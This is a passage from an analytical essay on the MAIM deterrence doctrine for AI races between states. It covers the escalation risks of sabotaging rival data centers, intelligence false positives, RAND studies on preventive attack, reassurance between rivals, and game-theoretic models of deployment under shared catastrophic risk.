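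With the joint off-switches that Hendrycks and colleagues mention, each country could halt the other's training through a system both had installed, so neither might need to leave its networks open to intruders. But a hacker might seize the switch, and a government that intended to break the agreement could train on chips it had never connected to a switch.

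## How each threat escalates

A deterrer that cannot rely on treaties or off-switches may have to carry out its threat, and the target will then decide how to respond. In a 2018 review for RAND, Mazarr reported that most classic studies of ordinary military deterrence describe denial as inherently more reliable than punishment. But those studies mostly concern armies placed to stop an invasion, whereas a state that wants to disable an AI program has to strike first on its rival's territory.

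### Whether denial stays steady when it means striking first

A government that puts soldiers in an invader's path shows that it values the territory behind them, and Snyder called such a local defense the surest sign it could give. An invader may doubt that the same government would punish it afterward, because punishing could widen the war. Zilincik and Sweijs add that a state can display its defenses in exercises, while its willingness to punish is harder to demonstrate, so a rival may be less likely to misread a threat of denial than a threat of punishment.

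A threat of sabotage has few of these advantages. Like a threat of punishment, it depends on a later decision to act, which fear of a wider war may prevent. It is also hard to demonstrate. If the deterrer showed that it could get into the target's computers, the target would fix the vulnerability. The deterrer could display its missiles without losing the ability to use them, but missiles that can reach a data center can also reach a command post, so the target could see the display as a threat to its military command.

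A defending army also leaves a peaceful neighbor fairly safe, while the ability to wreck data centers endangers every program, harmless or not. Mazarr's 2018 review warned that even ordinary forces deployed to deter may convince the other side that an attack is coming. The one advantage of a defending army that clearly carries over to sabotage is that the deterrer can still use it if deterrence fails, which helps the deterrer but does nothing to calm a crisis.

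Mazarr has since rejected MAIM on related grounds, arguing that it "inverts the true logic of Cold War MAD." MAD gave neither superpower a reason to strike first, whereas MAIM calls for striking first. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues expect MAIM to produce a hair-trigger standoff in which each country watches the other's laboratories with near paranoia.

### How a limited attack could grow

Suppose American radar detected a few missiles heading toward a data center in Virginia. Officials would have minutes to respond, and they could not be sure what the warheads contained, whether more missiles would follow, or whether the next ones would hit military headquarters. A cyberattack poses a slower version of the same problem. An intruder who enters a power company's network to shut down one data center may look exactly like one preparing to black out a region at the start of a war.

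Nuclear policy makes such mistakes more dangerous. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review said the United States might consider using nuclear weapons after a major non-nuclear attack on civilian infrastructure or on its nuclear command systems. Russia's published policy allows a nuclear response to attacks on sites that its nuclear forces need in order to retaliate. If a data center handled military communications as well as AI training, an attacker could come close to meeting one of these conditions without knowing it.

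Data centers also serve civilians. The Iranian drone strikes on Amazon's sites in the Gulf interrupted banking and deliveries. An attacker cannot tell from outside which hospitals or banks depend on a data center. A government whose citizens had lost access to their money would face pressure to retaliate, even if it believed the attacker only wanted to stop a training run.

Still, several attacks on nuclear facilities have stayed limited. Israel destroyed a Syrian reactor in 2007 and did not publicly admit it for more than a decade. Syria denied that it had been building a reactor and did not retaliate. In June 2025 Iran answered the American bombing of its nuclear sites by firing missiles at an American base in Qatar, after giving warning, and a ceasefire began the next day. Syria and Iran each avoided a larger war with a much stronger enemy. But the Iranian ceasefire lasted only about eight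 months, and the United States and China would each have less reason to accept an attack quietly.

Iran's experience also shows how secret sabotage can lead to open force. Stuxnet was followed by explosions at nuclear sites and the killing of scientists, then by the airstrikes of 2025 and the war of 2026. Iran kept recovering, and its enemies turned to heavier weapons. Failed sabotage was only one of several causes, since the 2015 nuclear agreement had collapsed and Israel was fighting Iran's allies. Sanctions also continued through most of this period, so the history is not good evidence for punishment either.

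The illustrative model suggests why a deterrer might deliberately move up the escalation ladder. If the target's program would otherwise succeed 80% of the time and cost the deterrer 100, an open strike that costs 20 and works 60% of the time is worth 28. If the deterrer can first try covert sabotage that costs 5 and works 40% of the time, then trying sabotage and striking openly only if it fails is worth about 44, which is better than striking openly at the start. But a deterrer that follows this plan has a 60% chance of having to launch the open strike.

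This calculation assumes that the failed sabotage does not put the target on guard. If it did, the later strike would be less likely to work and the target would be more ready to retaliate. A deterrer could also stop after the first failure, and should if the harms of the open strike would outweigh its benefits. But its leaders might find it humiliating to stop after announcing a red line.

### Acting on weak evidence

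A deterrer also has to decide which programs to attack. Suppose that 10% of the programs it suspects are dangerous, and that its intelligence agencies flag 90% of the dangerous programs and 20% of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 suspected programs, they would flag 90 dangerous ones and 180 harmless ones, so two in three flagged programs would be harmless.

No deterrer will ever face 1,000 such programs, but the same odds apply to a single one. They depend heavily on how common real danger is:

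| Share of suspected programs that are dangerous | Dangerous programs flagged, per 1,000 | Harmless programs flagged, per 1,000 | Share of flagged programs that are harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 198 | 96% |
| 10% | 90 | 180 | 67% |
| 50% | 450 | 100 | 18% |

In the illustrative model, a deterrer whose attack works 90% of the time gains on average by striking once the chance of real danger exceeds about 28%. In the middle row, that chance is 33% after a flag, so the deterrer would strike, knowing that the program is probably harmless.

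A second sign of danger, equally reliable and independent of the first, would help a great deal, because about 69% of the programs that showed both signs would be dangerous. But a deterrer that required both signs would overlook 19% of the dangerous programs, up from 10%, and would need time to gather the evidence. It may not wait if it thinks that a recursion could produce superintelligence within weeks, or that the target will soon finish a bunker. Two sources can also share an error, for instance if both rely on the same informant.

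An attack on a harmless program is especially hard to settle, because the target has no forbidden work to stop and would probably see the attack as plain aggression. Mistaken sanctions are easier to settle, because a deterrer that discovers its mistake can lift them and pay compensation.

Experts disagree about whether a faster race would make such mistakes more likely. In the Perry World House volume, Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger is a long period of uncertainty before advanced AI arrives, when governments do not know what their rivals have. Kreps thinks a faster, more open race might be safer because governments would come to share expectations. Miles Brundage, another contributor, thinks speed itself is dangerous because competitors cut corners, and because a state that believed a rival was about to neutralize its nuclear deterrent might feel it had to strike first.

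In the example, openness would lead intelligence agencies to flag fewer harmless programs, while a faster race would leave less time to look for a second sign. A race that was both fast and secretive would be the worst for a deterrer trying to avoid mistakes.

Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and at different times in different fields, so that no single moment threatens a rival with total defeat. This would give a deterrer more time to check its evidence but no clear signal to act on. Mazarr concedes that leaders' beliefs matter as much as the truth, and that governments expecting a sudden leap might attack even if none was coming.

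### How punishment becomes war

Mild punishment carries less danger of war, but it may also be too weak to deter. In the illustrative model, the penalty needed to deter rose from 75 to 795 when the prize was ten times larger. Ordinary sanctions are unlikely to inflict losses that large on a country that thinks its survival depends on superintelligence. A deterrer seeking a strong enough threat would soon be considering threats against the country's armed forces, leaders or cities.

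Economic pressure can also lead to war even if the deterrer never attacks. In July 1941 the United States froze Japanese assets and cut off most of Japan's oil, hoping to halt its expansion in Asia. Japan's leaders could calculate when their reserves would run out. They decided to seize the oil fields of the Dutch East Indies, and attacked Pearl Harbor to keep the American fleet from interfering.

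In a 2018 review, Mazarr uses Japan as an example of wishful thinking by a government that has already decided it must act, and warns that punishment can leave a state believing war is its only option. A country cut off from AI chips might similarly consider seizing the factories in Taiwan that make them. The comparison is imperfect because chip factories, which depend on foreign equipment and specialists, are harder to keep running under a new owner than oil fields.

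Targets tend to retaliate in kind, so the consequences depend on which threat the deterrer carries out. The United States and China could cut their 2025 tariffs within weeks because neither had destroyed anything. If the deterrer sank a ship, the target might sink one in return, and nobody could reverse either attack. Each side would also have fewer forces left to deter further attacks.

Retaliation for sabotage may be easier to contain when both countries have large AI programs, because the victim could sabotage the deterrer's program in return and both governments would understand the exchange. A deterrer with little AI of its own, such as Russia, has no comparable program to attack, so the victim would have to retaliate against something else. Denial can then turn into an exchange of punishments, even if the deterrer attacked only a data center.

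### When states would attack to stop a rival

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) uses three scenarios to consider what might happen if rapid progress continued toward AGI, defined as AI that matches or exceeds humans across a broad range of tasks. It concludes that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. It also finds that a state is more likely to start a preventive war to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one.

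This second finding reverses the situation most writers on MAIM have in mind, in which a country that is behind attacks the leader. A plausible explanation is that the leader would have better weapons and more to lose by letting others catch up, while a laggard would be attacking a country that was already growing stronger. If so, the leader might be the readiest to use a doctrine that makes sabotage acceptable, even though it has the least need of that doctrine for its own protection.

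The RAND version of the study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, identifies four variables. According to Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter that quotes the study at length, they are:

- the kind of shift in power that leaders expect;
- how well an attack would work;
- how much it would cost;
- whether leaders think that conflict with the rival is inevitable anyway.

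The risk is greatest when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the first country to keep its lead. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, a country that is behind has more reason to think it can catch up.

Clark infers that persuading leaders of AI's importance could make war more likely. MAIM faces this problem because governments will sabotage a rival's project only if they believe its superintelligence would be intolerable, and that belief could lead them to go to war instead.

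The RAND study recommends dispersing and fortifying data centers so that AGI development does not depend on a few vulnerable sites. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare for AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the race or slow it. This advice is the opposite of agreeing to stay vulnerable. It may work well once the defenses exist, but building them can tempt a rival to attack before the defenses are ready.

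Mazarr proposes combining resilience with formal commitments by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI programs. Both countries would also improve their intelligence about each other's progress and keep investing so that neither fell decisively behind. Mazarr acknowledges that the commitments would be weak by themselves, because the two governments do not trust each other.

### Reassuring a rival

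In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine how the United States could make such a promise believable. They assume its adversaries fear "trampling", the use of overwhelming AI to threaten another country's survival. The United States could try to convince them that it would not want to trample them, or it could change its incentives and options so that trampling became unattractive or impossible.

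Promises are hard to believe when one side may become much stronger. Suppose a government would lose 50 points by damaging its reputation if it broke a public promise, but would gain 100 points by dominating its rivals. An aggressive government could make the promise, wait until it had the advantage and then break it, so its rivals learn little from the promise. Patell and Guest add that intentions can change. A president who sincerely promises restraint may leave office or change their mind once domination is within reach.

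Rivals do not need complete reassurance, however. They may doubt that AI can give anyone a decisive advantage, that the United States will be the country to get it, or that it would use the advantage against them. If they give each of these an independent 50% chance, they see a 12.5% chance that all three happen. Measures that reduced only the last probability to 20% would lower the total to 5%, which might be enough to make waiting look better than war.

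Patell and Guest consider ways to reassure rivals, including diplomacy, stronger controls on how the government uses AI internally, and writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specifications for AI models. Reassurance may also have to cover private companies, since Chinese military researchers treated the success of Google DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo as a sign of American state power. Even completely successful reassurance would address only a rival's fear of domination, not its fear that American developers will lose control of their AI.

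### Why a shared danger may not restrain the race

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that a danger that threatens everyone might not restrain both countries the way nuclear weapons did. In its model, two players decide when to deploy AGI. The winner takes nearly everything, and a catastrophe harms both equally, whoever causes it.

Suppose that deployment carries a 10% risk of a catastrophe in which each player would lose 1,000, and otherwise gives 100 to whoever deploys first. A player that deploys first can expect 90 − 100 = −10. If its rival deploys first, it faces the same risk with no chance of the prize, so it can expect −100. Deploying first is better by 90. If each player would instead lose 10,000 in a catastrophe, the expected payoffs become −910 and −1,000, and the difference is still 90. Both players would prefer that nobody deployed, but the size of the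 catastrophe does not change how much a player gains by deploying before its rival.

Under some conditions, players deploy even though they expect to lose on average. The paper calls these conditions the "suicide region" and finds that the region grows as the catastrophe gets worse. Nuclear deterrence works differently because a first strike triggers retaliation that holding back can avoid, so a larger disaster gives each side more reason to hold back.

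This contrast depends on the assumptions that the rival will deploy if the player waits, that the risk is the same whoever deploys, and that second place is worth almost nothing. Changing the second assumption alone can weaken the result. If letting the rival go first cut the risk from 10% to 5%, perhaps because the rival no longer had to hurry, a player facing a loss of 10,000 could expect −500 from waiting and −910 from racing, so it would wait. Fearon and Mazarr both give reasons to doubt the third assumption, since a country that came second might keep its nuclear deterrent and catch up in some fields.

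The first assumption matters most for agreements. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* contrasts its result with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which two players can settle on safe development if they fear misaligned AI more than they value going first. That model describes the choice before a race begins, when a rival's acceleration is not yet certain, so the difference between the two results supports setting limits early.

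The size of the disaster affects the decision to sabotage a rival's program, even though it doesn't affect the decision to race. In the example, a rival's deployment would cause the other player an average loss of 100, so an attack with a 60% chance of preventing it would avert an average loss of 60. If the catastrophe meant a loss of 10,000, the same attack would avert an average loss of 600. A state that greatly feared losing control of AI might therefore accept very heavy losses in a war to stop a rival. The attack would make the world safer only if the attacker then stopped its own program, which could cause the same catastrophe.

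### The target's own threats

A target can try to prevent sabotage by threatening the saboteur. In *AI Security Priorities*, experts from industry, government and civil society ranked a national deterrence strategy as the most important of their proposals for protecting American AI. The United States has not said how it would respond if another state stole model weights or sabotaged a data center. Private companies own most of these assets, so a foreign government might reasonably think it could get away with an attack.

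The proposal calls for a detailed, largely classified policy to guide the government's response to different hostile acts, such as theft, sabotage or the coercion of employees. It also calls for a shorter public statement that would warn adversaries without specifying the exact response. *AI Security Priorities* cautions that such a statement could also draw attention to how valuable and vulnerable the facilities are. It adds that no government office is yet responsible for producing the policy.

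These threats would deter missile strikes better than hidden sabotage. The United States can usually identify who carried out a major cyberattack, but proving it in public is harder. *Can the United States Deter Threats from Uncertain Origins?* (Egel, Tarini and colleagues, 2023) studied cases including SolarWinds, a hacking campaign that spread through compromised software updates. It found that uncertainty about who carried out an attack, and how, limits the American response. Good defenses were probably the only way to make such attacks less effective.

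Egel and colleagues also think that the need to stay ambiguous probably limits how widely an attacker can use these methods. A threat of retaliation might therefore keep sabotage small by pushing the attacker toward deniable methods. That would reduce the immediate damage, but small attacks are also more likely to fail, and the attacker would then again have to choose between giving up and using open force.

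Counter-threats can make attacks less likely but more damaging. Suppose a promise of massive retaliation halves the chance of an attack, from 40% to 20%, but triples the total damage if one occurs. The expected damage rises by half. Promising a more proportionate response might avoid this, although an attacker with enough at stake would be more willing to accept that response. Any promise also sets a precedent. If the United States declared that sabotaging a data center justified sanctions or military action, China could apply the same rule to American sabotage.

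### Whether the race itself is to blame

Hendrycks and Khoja reply to many of these objections by arguing that the dangers come from the AI race and would exist without MAIM. The research on preventive attack supports this point, since none of its four variables requires a declared doctrine. Iran attacked data centers without one, and American defense analysts already publicly debate strikes on Chinese data centers.

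The danger would therefore remain without MAIM, but adopting MAIM could increase or reduce it. Armed forces that expect to disable a rival's AI program will look for targets and enter computer networks in advance, and the rival will discover some of these preparations. Accidents would also raise suspicions of sabotage. If engineers had wrongly blamed a foreign government for 1% of the interruptions in Meta's 2024 training run, they would have made about four false accusations.

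MAIM could also reduce the risk of war by giving a frightened government a milder option and its rival a warning. Suppose a race without the doctrine carries a 10% chance of preventive war. If MAIM replaced this with a 50% chance of sabotage, and one sabotage campaign in ten led to war, the chance of war would fall to 5%. If three in ten led to war, the chance would rise to 15%. The few historical cases involve much weaker targets, so they don't show which rate is more realistic for the United States and China.

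The reply also compares MAIM only with an unrestrained race, so it gives no reason to prefer MAIM to early limits, or to the resilience and mutual promises that Mazarr recommends. Hendrycks and Khoja argue separately that states cannot trust rivals with superintelligence. Patell and Guest object that they overlook the possibility of deliberately building trust. Patell and Guest's analysis suggests that Hendrycks and Khoja are mostly right when one country is certain to gain a decisive advantage, but that their argument is weaker while that country's rivals still doubt that it will.
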